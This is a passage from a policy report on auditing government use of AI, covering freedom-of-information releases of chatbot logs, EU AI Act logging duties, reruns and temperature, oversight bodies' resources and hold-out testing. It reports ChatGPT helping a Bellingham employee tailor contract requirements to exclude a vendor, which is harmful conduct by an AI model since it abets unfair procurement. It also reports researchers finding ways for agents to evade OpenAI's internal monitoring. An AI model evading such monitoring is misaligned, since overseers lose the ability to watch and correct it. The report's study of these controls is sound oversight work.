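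An earlier audit went better because the auditors had logs. In April 2025, a whistleblower at the National Labor Relations Board alleged that DOGE staff had gotten into the board's case system. GAO examined the sign-in logs for the team members' accounts and found no sign-ins between 16 April and 25 July 2025. That finding is firm for those dates, but it doesn't cover March, when the whistleblower said the team had arrived.

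### Chatbot histories released under information laws

Journalists and members of the public have sometimes obtained chat records through an ordinary information request. In January 2025 someone asked the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) for the full ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then technology secretary. The department refused because Kyle had used the account for both personal and official chats, and separating them in the exported data would have cost more than the legal limit of £600, or 24 hours of work (DSIT, *Export of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history*, 2025). It suggested asking for a plain-text copy of the official chats instead. It received that request the same day and released the prompts and answers a month later (DSIT, *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history*, 2025).

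Three days after that release, someone asked for the chats of four other ministers. DSIT (2025) refused the request as "vexatious", meaning here that answering it would be too great a burden. Its search had returned a lot of material, with potentially exempt information scattered through it.

The plain-text format makes the answers harder to check. ChatGPT's export also includes a file of metadata about the user's interactions, which is the most likely place to find which model replied.

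UK freedom-of-information law covers the prompts officials write for work and the AI's answers. Under *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, guidance from the UK's information-rights regulator (the ICO), an authority must search an AI tool that keeps past conversations, and should move official content into its own records system. The authority also can't withhold an AI's answer merely because it is inaccurate. The UK rule is broader than the US federal test, but it applies only to what the authority still holds when the request arrives.

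In the United States, government bodies have responded differently to requests for records of their AI use. The Texas transportation department released numerous employee conversations with ChatGPT in 2025, and the VA released records confirming that it had used AI in repealing guidance documents, according to Democracy Forward, a legal group that requests and sues for such material. The Department of Housing and Urban Development refused to release the prompts and answers it had used in making policy, citing the exemption for discussions that precede a decision. The city of Colorado Springs refused to release its mayor's conversations with AI. As of September 2026, no court had published a decision on whether such conversations are open to the public, according to the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government's conversations with AI accessible under public records laws*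 (2026).

Bellingham, a city of 97,000 in Washington state, released the most revealing ChatGPT logs. OPB's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025) reports that two public broadcasters asked nearly a dozen of the state's cities for two years of these logs, and that Bellingham and Everett replied fastest and most fully.

The logs showed that an employee preparing a competition to supply the city's billing software asked ChatGPT for requirements that would favour VertexOne over a rival company, Origin SmartCity. Later the employee asked it to tailor a requirement to exclude Origin "without explicitly saying so". ChatGPT complied without questioning the request, and its wording went into the final document. At least 16 of the 350 requirements matched its text exactly, according to KNKX's *Bellingham staffer asked ChatGPT to ‘exclude’ vendor from city contract*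 (2026). VertexOne won with a bid about $1 million higher than Origin's.

The logs are not enough to establish how much those requirements mattered. Colleagues had already seen demonstrations and strongly preferred VertexOne, and every member of the selection committee gave it full marks on everything except price. The city hired an independent investigator, and the mayor said there was more context than the messages showed. A procurement-fraud lawyer told KNKX that cases like this usually come to light through a whistleblower, because a biased requirement can look like an ordinary technical one. An auditor with only the 350 requirements would have struggled to spot the ones aimed at Origin.

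### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets rules mainly by what a system is for, whereas US records law depends on what staff did with a piece of text. Under the Act, many of the systems that public bodies use to decide who gets, keeps or repays essential benefits are classed as high-risk. So are many that help examine asylum, visa and residence applications, assess evidence or a person's risk of offending for the police, or help judges research and interpret facts and law.

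The EU's 2026 amendments postponed the start of the duties for these systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems that public authorities start using before that date have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless their design changes significantly first.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people identify risks, notice substantial changes and monitor how the system works. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the Act lists what the logs must contain at a minimum, including the database searched and the input that led to a match. It has no such list for benefits systems, so a supplier could log the time of each use and any technical faults, leave out the text of prompts and answers, and argue that it had complied.

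Under Articles 19 and 26, the supplier and the public body must each keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. For benefits decisions, a suitable period must arguably last as long as an appeal can, but an agency that wants to save effort will go by the six-month minimum.

Article 27 requires a public body to assess the effects on fundamental rights before it first uses most high-risk systems. The body must describe how, how long and how often it will use the system, which groups the system may affect, the likely harms, the human oversight, and what it will do if things go wrong, including how people can complain. It must then report the results to a regulator. An auditor could use the list of groups to decide which to sample more heavily, which would help her find errors such as those affecting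 people with one kind of foreign birth certificate.

The public body must tell the person affected that it is using a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about her, with some exceptions in policing. Under Article 86 she can also ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, if the decision seriously affects her and she considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, so its starting date is less clear, but it will be hard to use until the rules that define high-risk systems apply.

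The officer's chatbot might not have to follow these rules. The Act exempts a system that only performs a "preparatory task" for an assessment and poses no significant risk, and an agency could describe summarising a file that way. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, which in EU law includes automated processing that evaluates someone's health or performance at work. A summary of whether a claimant can stand for long comes close to that, so lawyers could argue for or against the exemption.

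If an agency uses a general-purpose chatbot to decide benefits, which its seller doesn't intend it to do, the agency can become the "provider" in law and take on the supplier's duties, including those on logging and technical documentation. An officer who pastes files into the chatbot on his own initiative could make the agency a provider without his managers knowing.

### The court ruling on explaining automated decisions

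EU data protection law already applies, regardless of the AI Act's timetable. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated check suggested that the customer couldn't be relied on to pay. The credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, would not properly explain the result, partly on grounds of trade secrecy. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), on 27 February 2025.

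The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. It may be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. For example, the credit agency might say that the customer would have passed with two more years at the same address.

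The court also ruled that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law can't impose a blanket ban on disclosing trade secrets. This rule would have been useful to the Idaho claimants, whose state had called its care-budget formula a trade secret.

The right covers only decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. The court read this fairly broadly in the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, treating a credit score as a decision in itself if the lender relies heavily on it. The warehouse worker could argue that the officer relied just as heavily on the summary. But a summary isn't a score, and the officer drew his own conclusion from it, so the outcome would be uncertain.

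Under the same law, she can more simply ask the agency for a copy of a summary of her medical file. The summary is personal data about her, so she doesn't have to prove that a machine made the decision. With some exceptions, the agency has to provide the summary if it still has one.

### Reconstructing a refused benefit

Suppose the warehouse worker claims her benefit in an EU country in 2028, and the agency accepts that its summarising tool is high-risk. The agency refuses her claim on 1 March. She asks for an explanation under Article 86 and learns that AI summarised her file, that an officer made the decision, and that he found nothing to rule out standing work. This answer may be honest, but it doesn't mention the surgeon's letter, because the officer never saw page 96.

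To reconstruct what happened, an expert would want:

- the AI model and its exact version;
- the standing instructions, which the supplier or the agency places ahead of every prompt;
- the officer's prompt;
- the source documents, with a note of which pages reached the model;
- the output, in this case the summary;
- the settings, such as how much randomness the tool allowed;
- the officer's edits to any text that AI had drafted.

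The note about pages is easy to forget. If the tool searches the file first, as Elsa does, and the search skipped page 96, replacing the model would not fix the error.

None of the three sets of rules secures the whole list.

| Item | US federal records guidance | EU AI Act, if high-risk | EU data protection law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and version | No duty to keep a commercial model | Supplier documents the version, but need not keep the model running | No |
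| Standing instructions | Likely, if the agency wrote, saved and used them | Perhaps, in the supplier's documentation | No |
| Prompt | If saved and used officially, but perhaps only briefly | Not specified, though a log may include it | A copy of her data in it, if it still exists |
| Source documents | Yes, in the case file | Not specified | A copy of her data |
| Output | If saved and used officially, but perhaps only briefly | Not specified, though a log may include it | A copy, if it still exists |
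| Settings | Not specified | Perhaps, in the supplier's documentation | No |
| Official's edits | Final letter yes, private drafts usually no | No | A copy of her data in any surviving draft |

If the decision were fully automated, she would also get the explanation required by *Dun & Bradstreet*, which would include some information about how the system used her data, but not the items themselves.

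The summary is the most useful item for her own appeal because it leaves out the letter. The prompt shows whether the officer caused the omission, for example by asking only about her work history. The tool's version, instructions and settings matter more to an auditor checking whether it also leaves out other people's letters.

Even if the log contains everything, the agency could delete it before her case reaches court. Suppose the agency rejects her internal appeal in July and a court hears her case the following spring. If the agency keeps logs for exactly six months, it will delete hers on 1 September. She has to ask for it before then, and most people without a lawyer won't know that.

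Standing instructions are the easiest item to publish, because they needn't contain anything about a claimant. The SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the US federal government, announced in *From the Desk of the Chief Counsel* (2025) that it had put its standing instructions online for other agencies to reuse. The published instructions don't include any that the supplier adds.

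### Why a rerun can give a different answer

With all seven items, the expert can run the tool again, but she may still get a different summary. A language model gives each possible next piece of text a score and turns the scores into probabilities, and the tool then usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, controls how much the lower-scoring options matter. The probability of option i, with score zᵢ, is

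pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T).

Suppose the model's next sentence can open in only two ways. An opening about her work history has a score of 2, and one about the surgeon has a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, the model produces the opening about the surgeon 27% of the time. At 0.5 this falls to 12%, and near zero it almost never happens. A real summary involves hundreds of such choices, and each affects the next.

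Lowering the temperature makes the tool more repeatable, but in this example it would leave the surgeon out more consistently. It also doesn't guarantee identical text. Computers round numbers as they add them, and the order of the additions can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference in rounding can change which one the model picks, and the texts diverge from there. Agencies that run a model on their own computers can remove most of this variation with some engineering work, but someone using a commercial chat window usually can't even see the temperature setting.

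One rerun is therefore poor evidence of what the officer read. If the tool omits the letter 30% of the time, a single rerun will include it 70% of the time, and the agency may wrongly conclude that the officer saw it. Twenty reruns are better. If eight omit the letter, the tool clearly has a problem, though nobody can say whether the officer's summary omitted it too. If none do, the true omission rate could still be as high as about 14%, because at that rate all twenty reruns would include the letter 5% of the time (0.86²⁰).

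Rerunning a saved prompt is a useful check only if the original model is still available. Suppliers retire old models, and an agency can switch suppliers for reasons unrelated to accuracy, as the FDA did with Elsa. Carvao points out in *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy* that a new supplier's system may notice, downplay or miss different things. A rerun on the new system therefore doesn't show the court how the original model behaves. An agency that uses a freely downloadable model can keep a copy for as long as it likes, which is a good reason to consider one for decisions that people often appeal. With a commercial model, the agency has to negotiate for continued access or rely on the saved output.

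### Cost, privacy and candour

Lack of storage space is a weak excuse for deleting prompts and answers. A prompt and a one-page summary take up perhaps 10 kilobytes as text, so a million of them would fit on a cheap memory stick. The 140-page file is already in the agency's system, so the log only needs to point to the right version of it.

Finding, sorting and redacting the material costs far more, as the two British refusals show, but the cost depends on how the agency filed the material. DSIT had trouble with Kyle's history because one account held both personal and official chats. If a tool saves each summary in the claimant's file when the officer creates it, staff can find the summary as easily as the letter refusing the claim.

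AI may also increase the number of requests. Staff who handle requests have told the ICO that those drafted with AI can be very long, repetitive and too broad, and the ICO thinks AI drafting may explain part of the rise in requests during 2025. It suggests that authorities could use AI themselves to sort requests and find documents. Someone may then have to check whether the authority's AI missed a prompt covered by an AI-drafted request. The US National Archives, which advises agencies on AI records, itself uses Gemini for summarising and drafting, according to its *Inventory of NARA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use Cases*.

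Privacy is a better reason to limit logging. The officer's prompt contained a full medical file, and a log that copies the file creates another place it could leak from, possibly a supplier's server in another country. Under EU law, agencies must not keep personal data longer than they need it, and a claimant who was granted a benefit without trouble may prefer that the agency delete the log. It would help if logs pointed to documents instead of copying them, and if agencies kept the logs under their own control and deleted them once nobody can appeal. Logs also record how employees work, and staff may reasonably object if managers browse them to judge people by the questions they ask.

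The argument about candour is that officials need to try out bad ideas in private. Freedom-of-information laws often protect drafts and advice for this reason, and there is a fair case for extending the protection to a minister who asks a chatbot for the strongest objections to a policy. The case is much weaker for decisions about individuals. When an officer asks a chatbot for a one-page summary of a disability file, the request reveals very little about the officer, and the chance that someone else might read the summary won't make it less frank.

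An agency could also protect candour without destroying records, by keeping the exchange and showing it only to the auditor, the appeals office and the person affected. For decisions about individuals, I would expect an agency to save the prompt and any AI text the official read before deciding, until the time for appeals and audits has run out.

After Bellingham, strict logging may lead city employees to use chatbots on personal phones, either because they want help with something improper or because they are honest but dislike being watched. The city would then have less evidence than before. Giving staff an approved tool that works well, and telling them plainly who can read the logs, would remove some of the temptation for honest employees.

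## The gap in staff, money and access between governments and AI developers

A full log is of little use to an overseer who can't obtain or understand it. Public bodies can be short of people who know how AI models behave, computing power to test them, and access to what developers keep private. The UK's AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the EU's AI Office exist partly to fill these gaps. They study whole models, often for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and none of them hears appeals from people refused a benefit. A tribunal will seldom be as well equipped, but it also needs much less expertise, computing power and access.

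### Staff, budgets and pay

The UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff by spring 2026 and had tested over 30 advanced models, according to DSIT (2026), its parent department. The institute lists senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind among its staff. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax, and turning to a custom algorithm when it refused. Many people who can do this work well have worked for a developer or could easily get a job at one. Their experience helps the institute, but some are testing products from a former or possible future employer.

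The US centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). IFP, a Washington think tank that wants the centre to grow, counts part of a two-year loan and puts the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million. The White House asked Congress for $27 million for 2027, and IFP estimates that the centre would need $84 million to do everything the administration's AI plan assigns to it. IFP budgets about $350,000 a year for each technical employee, including overheads, based on a salary of $195,200 at the top of the ordinary federal pay scale. At that rate, $10 million would pay for about 28 technical employees, with nothing left for computing.

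The European Commission put the AI Office's staff at more than 125 in 2025, but that total included lawyers, economists and administrators as well as technical specialists.

OpenAI and Anthropic each employ thousands of people. In 2025 both advertised research jobs with base salaries above $300,000, plus shares, while the UK institute advertised salaries of up to about £145,000, close to the top of the US federal scale. In November 2026 Anthropic raised about $81 billion by selling shares to the public, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. That is about a thousand times the UK institute's present annual budget. The comparison is a little unfair because developers, unlike overseers, have to spend heavily on building models and serving customers, but the two compete for the same researchers.

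The British government has promised the institute another £120 million (HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026)). Spread over three years, this would raise its budget by roughly two-thirds.

Reorganisations and changes of leadership can hold these bodies back even when they have money. In July 2026 the new British government decided to disband DSIT. Computer Weekly reported a warning from Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, that such a change takes 12 months, long enough for about three generations of the most advanced models. The US centre hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and in November the centre still had no permanent head.

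Money alone doesn't solve the staffing problem. The US Defense Department has far more money than any benefits agency, and in February 2026 it reported 378 uses of AI. Yet GAO found in October that the department's office for responsible AI use had workforce problems, and recommended addressing them.

### The cost of testing a model

In July 2026 the UK institute warned that cheap tests can understate what a model can do, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026)). Suppose a model breaks into a practice network on 2% of its attempts. A tester who can afford ten attempts has an 18% chance of seeing it succeed, and so will probably report that the model can't do it. A tester who can afford 200 attempts has a 98% chance of seeing it succeed.

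The results also take time to interpret. IFP points out that evaluators have to go through hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether it found a real solution or failed only because the question was flawed.

Developers can use AI on a scale that public testers can't. In November 2026 OpenAI reported, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. That is $600,000 over 250 working days, so the US centre's entire $10 million would cover the same use for about 17 researchers. OpenAI pays less than list price for its own models and may let outside testers use them free, but free access leaves the testers dependent on the company they are testing.

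A new British laboratory for detecting biological threats has a similar arrangement. HM Treasury is giving it £100 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic are providing up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The laboratory doesn't inspect AI companies, so there is no direct conflict of interest. But if the credits ran out, the government would have to pay for the models or have the laboratory do less. A minister who thought one of these companies needed stricter rules would also know that the laboratory relied on that company.

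### What governments can demand and what companies volunteer

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest legal powers of the three bodies. Under Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents and information from the maker of a general-purpose model. If those are not enough to judge compliance, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk, it can evaluate the model, or appoint outside experts to do so, and request access to it, including its source code. It can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since 2 August 2026.

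The UK institute has no comparable power over developers and relies on agreements with them, so a company can refuse access or later reduce it. A minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that developers give the institute early access because they respect it. This may well be true, and a tester that companies trust may learn things they would never put in a formal reply to a regulator.

According to Westminster Brief, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds asked in the House of Commons in May whether Britain should reconsider its voluntary approach, since the institute's work had not stopped the chatbot Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images. A right to test models would have helped only if the institute had also tested for that kind of harm and someone had the power to act on the result.

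The US centre also depends on agreements. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 that would give the centre a basis in law. Other parts of the government may have even less access. According to IFP, the federal agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure still couldn't use Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, weeks after Anthropic released it.

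The centre has also stopped publishing its test results, so an inspector general who wants to know how a model performed in its tests can no longer look up new results. In June, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to the White House about the change, citing reports that the centre had been ordered to stop publishing. By November, the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and asked its officials to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News. Critics fear that politicians could change or suppress the centre's findings to please the industry, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring it more money and attention.

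### The lawsuit over the federal review of new models

In August 2026 the White House finished a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release but did not publish it, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under freedom-of-information law and on 1 September sued two White House offices and the Commerce and Treasury departments. In its complaint, the group called the framework a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

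*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the nonprofit's case that the executive branch is in effect choosing which companies may release their products and which customers may have them, without a statute or any check by Congress or outside experts. The administration calls the framework voluntary. If it is, "choosing" is too strong a word, but outsiders cannot tell without seeing the terms.

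The government quickly released 132 pages, but they revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). In mid-September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the text of the framework, the terms given to companies for a related information-sharing scheme, the names of the "trusted partners", and the legal authority for both programmes.

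Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reported that on 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages. One was the seven-page framework, dated 31 July. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that the government refused despite an agreement between the two sides in September.

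The government cited three exemptions for the framework: classified information, information that another law protects, and privileged internal documents. It may have good reasons to hide how it tests for hacking ability, because a hostile state could learn from the details. It is harder to see why the legal authority for a voluntary programme should be secret. If officials have already shown the framework to companies, they will struggle to argue that it is an internal document, though the other two exemptions might still apply.

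The secrecy also matters to other public bodies. A benefits agency choosing a chatbot might assume that a model that passed the federal review is safe to use on claimants' files, but it can't find out whether the reviewers tested for that.

### Outside assessors inside the companies

In October and November 2026, two developers announced arrangements that give private organisations closer access than most public bodies have. Anthropic described its arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October. Six staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, now have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

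OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison fits in terms of daily access. But in the United States, a bank's resident examiners work for a public regulator, and the bank can't end the arrangement because it dislikes their findings. METR has no such legal power, and it has no duty to answer to a legislature or to the people whose files a model has summarised.

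Two METR reports from October show what close access can reveal. On 20 October METR published its review of part of an Anthropic risk report. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", where misalignment means that the models have aims their developers did not intend.

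METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even an expert outsider with only the published report would therefore have had too much confidence in the monitoring. The review came five days after Anthropic announced the new arrangement, so most of the work was probably done under earlier terms.

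Even with this access, METR was not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. More documents can show that a safeguard is missing, but nobody yet has a reliable test for what a model will do in new situations.

The other report, published two days later, covered OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, tested it for three weeks. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and that when they began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to these runs for its most capable models. A public tester with a hundred staff but only an ordinary customer's account could easily learn less than these two researchers did in three weeks with good access.

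### What a benefits tribunal needs

The warehouse worker's tribunal has to decide whether she qualifies for a benefit, not whether a model might help someone build a weapon or deceive its developer. If it also wants to know whether AI contributed to a wrong refusal, it can start by comparing the summary with the file.

| | Judging a whole model | Checking one benefits decision |
|---|---|---|
| People | Researchers who can design tests and interpret the results | Someone who knows benefits law and has time to read 140 pages |
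| Computing power | Possibly millions of dollars a year | None to read the file, a few dollars to rerun the tool |
| Access | Unreleased models, internal tests and details of training | The file, the prompt, the summary and the model's version |

The computing is cheap. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. A 140-page file might contain 100,000 tokens. At $5 per million tokens, processing it once costs 50 cents, and twenty reruns cost $10. An auditor could put 400 such files through the tool for about $200, plus a little for the summaries. If she then spends three hours reading each file to see what the summaries left out, that takes 1,200 hours, or about eight months. So an ordinary overseer's main expense is people who can read files, and they don't need to understand how a model works inside.

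Access is still a problem, but the agency, not the developer, holds most of what the tribunal needs. The tribunal can ask the agency for the summary and the prompt. If the agency has deleted them, having someone inside Anthropic or OpenAI would be unlikely to help.

An agency or audit office needs some technical staff to answer questions that one file can't, such as whether the tool often omits surgeons' letters, or whether a new version does so more than the old one. *AI in Regulation* and the Dutch audits both assume that somebody in government can ask a supplier sensible questions. John Nay and Troy Paredes go further in The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Policy and Practice on AI’s Frontier*, arguing that ordinary regulators should hire AI engineers to work alongside their lawyers. For example, the lawyers could write questions about what a rule requires, and the engineers could put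 them to a model many times and measure how often it gets the rule right. This test is useful and far cheaper than the work of the national institutes. Nay and Paredes also propose that regulators use AI to review applications, but they have a commercial interest in that proposal because both work for Norm Ai, which sells AI for legal and compliance work.

In principle, a national institute could do this testing once for hundreds of agencies. IFP's list of questions for the US centre includes whether agencies can safely use a given system, and the loan to the centre was partly for this purpose. But the core tests IFP proposes for a small centre cover weapons, cyberattacks, and Chinese models' propaganda and hidden vulnerabilities, so a model could pass them all and still leave out page 96.

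### Whether governments adopt AI too slowly

The researcher Lizka Vaintrob argued in 2025 that the US government was falling behind because it was adopting AI too slowly. Between 2017 and 2023, the share of job advertisements that were for AI jobs rose from 0.5% to 2% in the private sector but stayed at about 0.25% in the public sector. In a late-2024 survey of IT decision-makers in public-sector and nonprofit organisations, only 12% said theirs had adopted generative AI. Vaintrob expected the gap to widen, because agencies have old computer systems, slow purchasing rules and staff who risk blame for a failed experiment but get little reward for a successful one.

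The argument has three parts. First, a government without good AI tools may be unable to respond to problems that AI causes or speeds up, such as companies' AI systems taking important actions faster than regulators can follow. Second, power may shift to those who use AI well, including lobbyists, AI companies and whichever parts of the government adopt it first. Third, if agencies delay, a crisis may force them to automate in a hurry, with less time to test tools or train staff, and they may have fewer suppliers to choose from by then.

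If an appeals office refuses to use AI until its backlog is five times larger, it will have to buy a tool quickly, without anyone who knows how the tool fails. An office that starts earlier can test one on old cases while its staff still have time to read the files themselves.

The opposing worry is that hasty adoption deepens dependence on suppliers. Vaintrob shares it, and warned that AI companies could use their position as suppliers to gain special advantages or avoid oversight. Agencies could also come to rely on systems that someone has subtly shaped to serve an agenda. Vaintrob proposed speeding up low-risk uses and keeping strong safeguards where a mistake would be serious, instead of arguing about adoption as a whole. Vaintrob also wanted people outside the government to prepare tools and independent auditors in case the government moved too slowly. But an agency would still have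 to buy and approve an outside tool and train its staff to use it, which could take as long in a crisis as building its own.

Since then, adoption has sped up more than predicted. US agencies now list thousands of uses of AI, though many of these have not started. At DSIT, 57% of staff said AI tools saved them at least an hour a week, compared with 27% across the civil service. The gaps in the US inventory and the short-staffed FDA's untested AI tool, Elsa, suggest that safeguards have not kept up.

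Vaintrob's argument for moving early therefore applies better to testing tools than to buying more of them, because an office that tries a tool on finished cases can still decide not to use it.

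## Proposals for an independent check

An agency can test a tool on finished cases to find out whether the tool overlooks evidence, but this won't show how officers behave once they use it every day. The results also go out of date when the supplier changes the model. Engstrom and Ho therefore proposed that agencies keep testing a tool after they start using it, by deciding a random share of new cases without it. Other proposals would use AI to check AI, loosen agencies' ties to their suppliers, or build expertise inside government.

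### Deciding some claims without AI

Engstrom and Ho propose prospective benchmarking. The Social Security Administration, for example, would switch off its tool for finding errors in draft decisions in a random set of cases, then compare the results with cases where the tool was on. Because the cases are chosen at random, the two sets are alike on average, so a large difference in results probably comes from the tool. The agency had judged another of its tools by comparing offices that volunteered to use it with offices that refused, which can't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of an enthusiastic manager.

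Suppose a benefits agency decides 20,000 claims a year and appeals overturn about 10% of its decisions. It picks 400 claims at random, and officers decide those by reading the whole file without AI. The margin of error for the share overturned among the 400 is

1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 400) ≈ 0.029,

or about three percentage points either way. The other 19,600 claims add very little uncertainty. If the true rates in the two groups differ by about four points, the agency will detect the difference roughly four times out of five.

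A four-point gap is large and would mean nearly 800 extra faulty decisions a year. If the AI raised the rate from 10% to 12%, about 390 more decisions would be faulty, and the test would miss the increase about three times out of four. The agency would have to hold out almost 2,000 claims, a tenth of its caseload, to detect a gap that small reliably. It could instead combine five years of results, but by then the supplier will probably have replaced the model. Like any random sample, the 400 claims will also reveal little about harm to small groups.

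Appeals are a convenient but flawed measure of the quality of decisions, because people don't appeal when they are wrongly granted a benefit. If a chatbot writes more convincing refusal letters, fewer people may appeal, which would make the AI-aided decisions look better even if they were no more accurate. An appeals office that uses the same model as the agency may also overlook the evidence the agency missed and uphold the refusal.

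A better measure is to have experienced staff decide 400 claims from each group again, without seeing any AI output or knowing which group a claim came from. At three hours a file, this takes about 16 months of one person's time, and with 400 claims per group the agency can expect to detect only gaps of about six points or more. But the result doesn't depend on who appealed or what software the appeals office uses.

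The agency should choose its measure before it sees any results. Engstrom and Ho describe Sunnyvale, a California city that President Clinton held up as a model in 1993 because it measured every department's performance. When its overall score dropped, the city changed the weights, and when that didn't help, it abandoned the score.

The hold-out takes fairly little extra staff time. If an unaided decision takes three hours and an AI-aided one takes an hour, the 400 held-out claims need 800 extra hours, or a little over five months of one officer's work. Engstrom and Ho see the main drawback as the loss of whatever benefit the AI would have brought to the people held out.

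The 400 people in the held-out group did not volunteer, and some may wait longer or get a worse decision because of a random draw. Engstrom and Ho accept that this objection is strong once a tool has proved itself. Before then, nobody knows which group is better off, and the other 19,600 people are also part of an experiment. The agency can reduce the unfairness by putting the held-out claims at the front of the queue. If the AI turns out to be more accurate, the agency can easily reopen the few refusals among the 400. If the AI turns out to be less accurate, the agency has to correct decisions for a much larger group, but it might never have discovered the problem without the test.

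Engstrom and Ho also argue that hold-outs keep some staff in practice at deciding cases unaided. If 400 claims were spread among 100 officers, each would decide only four a year, too few to stay in practice. A rotating team of ten would get 40 each, or nearly one a week. New recruits are a harder problem, because officers who have always used the tool may have learned to look only for what it flags. Engstrom and Ho would put people with long experience from before the tool on the team, but in ten years few of them will be left. The held-out decisions may then get worse, which would make the AI look better even if it hasn't improved. Training every new officer on whole files before giving them the tool would help.

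Staff can also distort the test. An officer who fears for his job may take unusual care over the held-out claims, and one who likes the tool may rush them. Engstrom and Ho suggest having teams do the work, since it is harder for a whole team to cheat. A busy officer may also paste a held-out claim into a chatbot, a risk that didn't exist in 2020. A ban may not prevent this, since Judge Neals's intern used ChatGPT despite two bans.

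Few agencies are likely to run such a test unless prompted, because they have more to gain from announcing successes than from finding failures. Engstrom and Ho suggest that Congress or the President could require it, or that courts could treat reliance on an untested tool as arbitrary. Congress could also tell courts to defer more to agencies that have run it. The federal safeguards for high-impact AI include testing and monitoring, but an agency can do both without holding back any cases.

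### AI that checks AI

A hold-out can show that an agency's tool wrongly refuses too many people, but not which people. Agencies don't have the staff to find them by looking through all the files. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) argues that an AI system could in theory check every decision another system makes, compare similar cases, detect when results drift over time, and pass doubtful decisions to a person. Caputo accepts that people may prefer human oversight, but says that the alternative to AI review is often no review at all.

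This argument is still strong even if the two systems share many errors. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.6, the second model flagged 380 of 10,000 files, and staff who read those could correct 190 of the tool's 500 mistakes. If they read 380 files chosen at random, they would find about 19 mistakes. Running the second model on all 10,000 files would cost about $5,000 at the earlier price of 50 cents a file, much less than paying one person for the seven or eight months needed to read the flagged files.

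The other 310 mistakes remain in the files where the models agree. That is no worse than having no review, as long as the agency doesn't treat those files as checked and still samples some of them.

Appeals are different because the claimant is entitled to have someone consider her case, so without AI review a person would read the file. If the warehouse worker's appeal goes to a model that also overlooks page 96, she loses that human reading. Caputo's argument is therefore much stronger for audits, and for refusals that nobody appeals, than for appeals.

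#### Caputo's conditions

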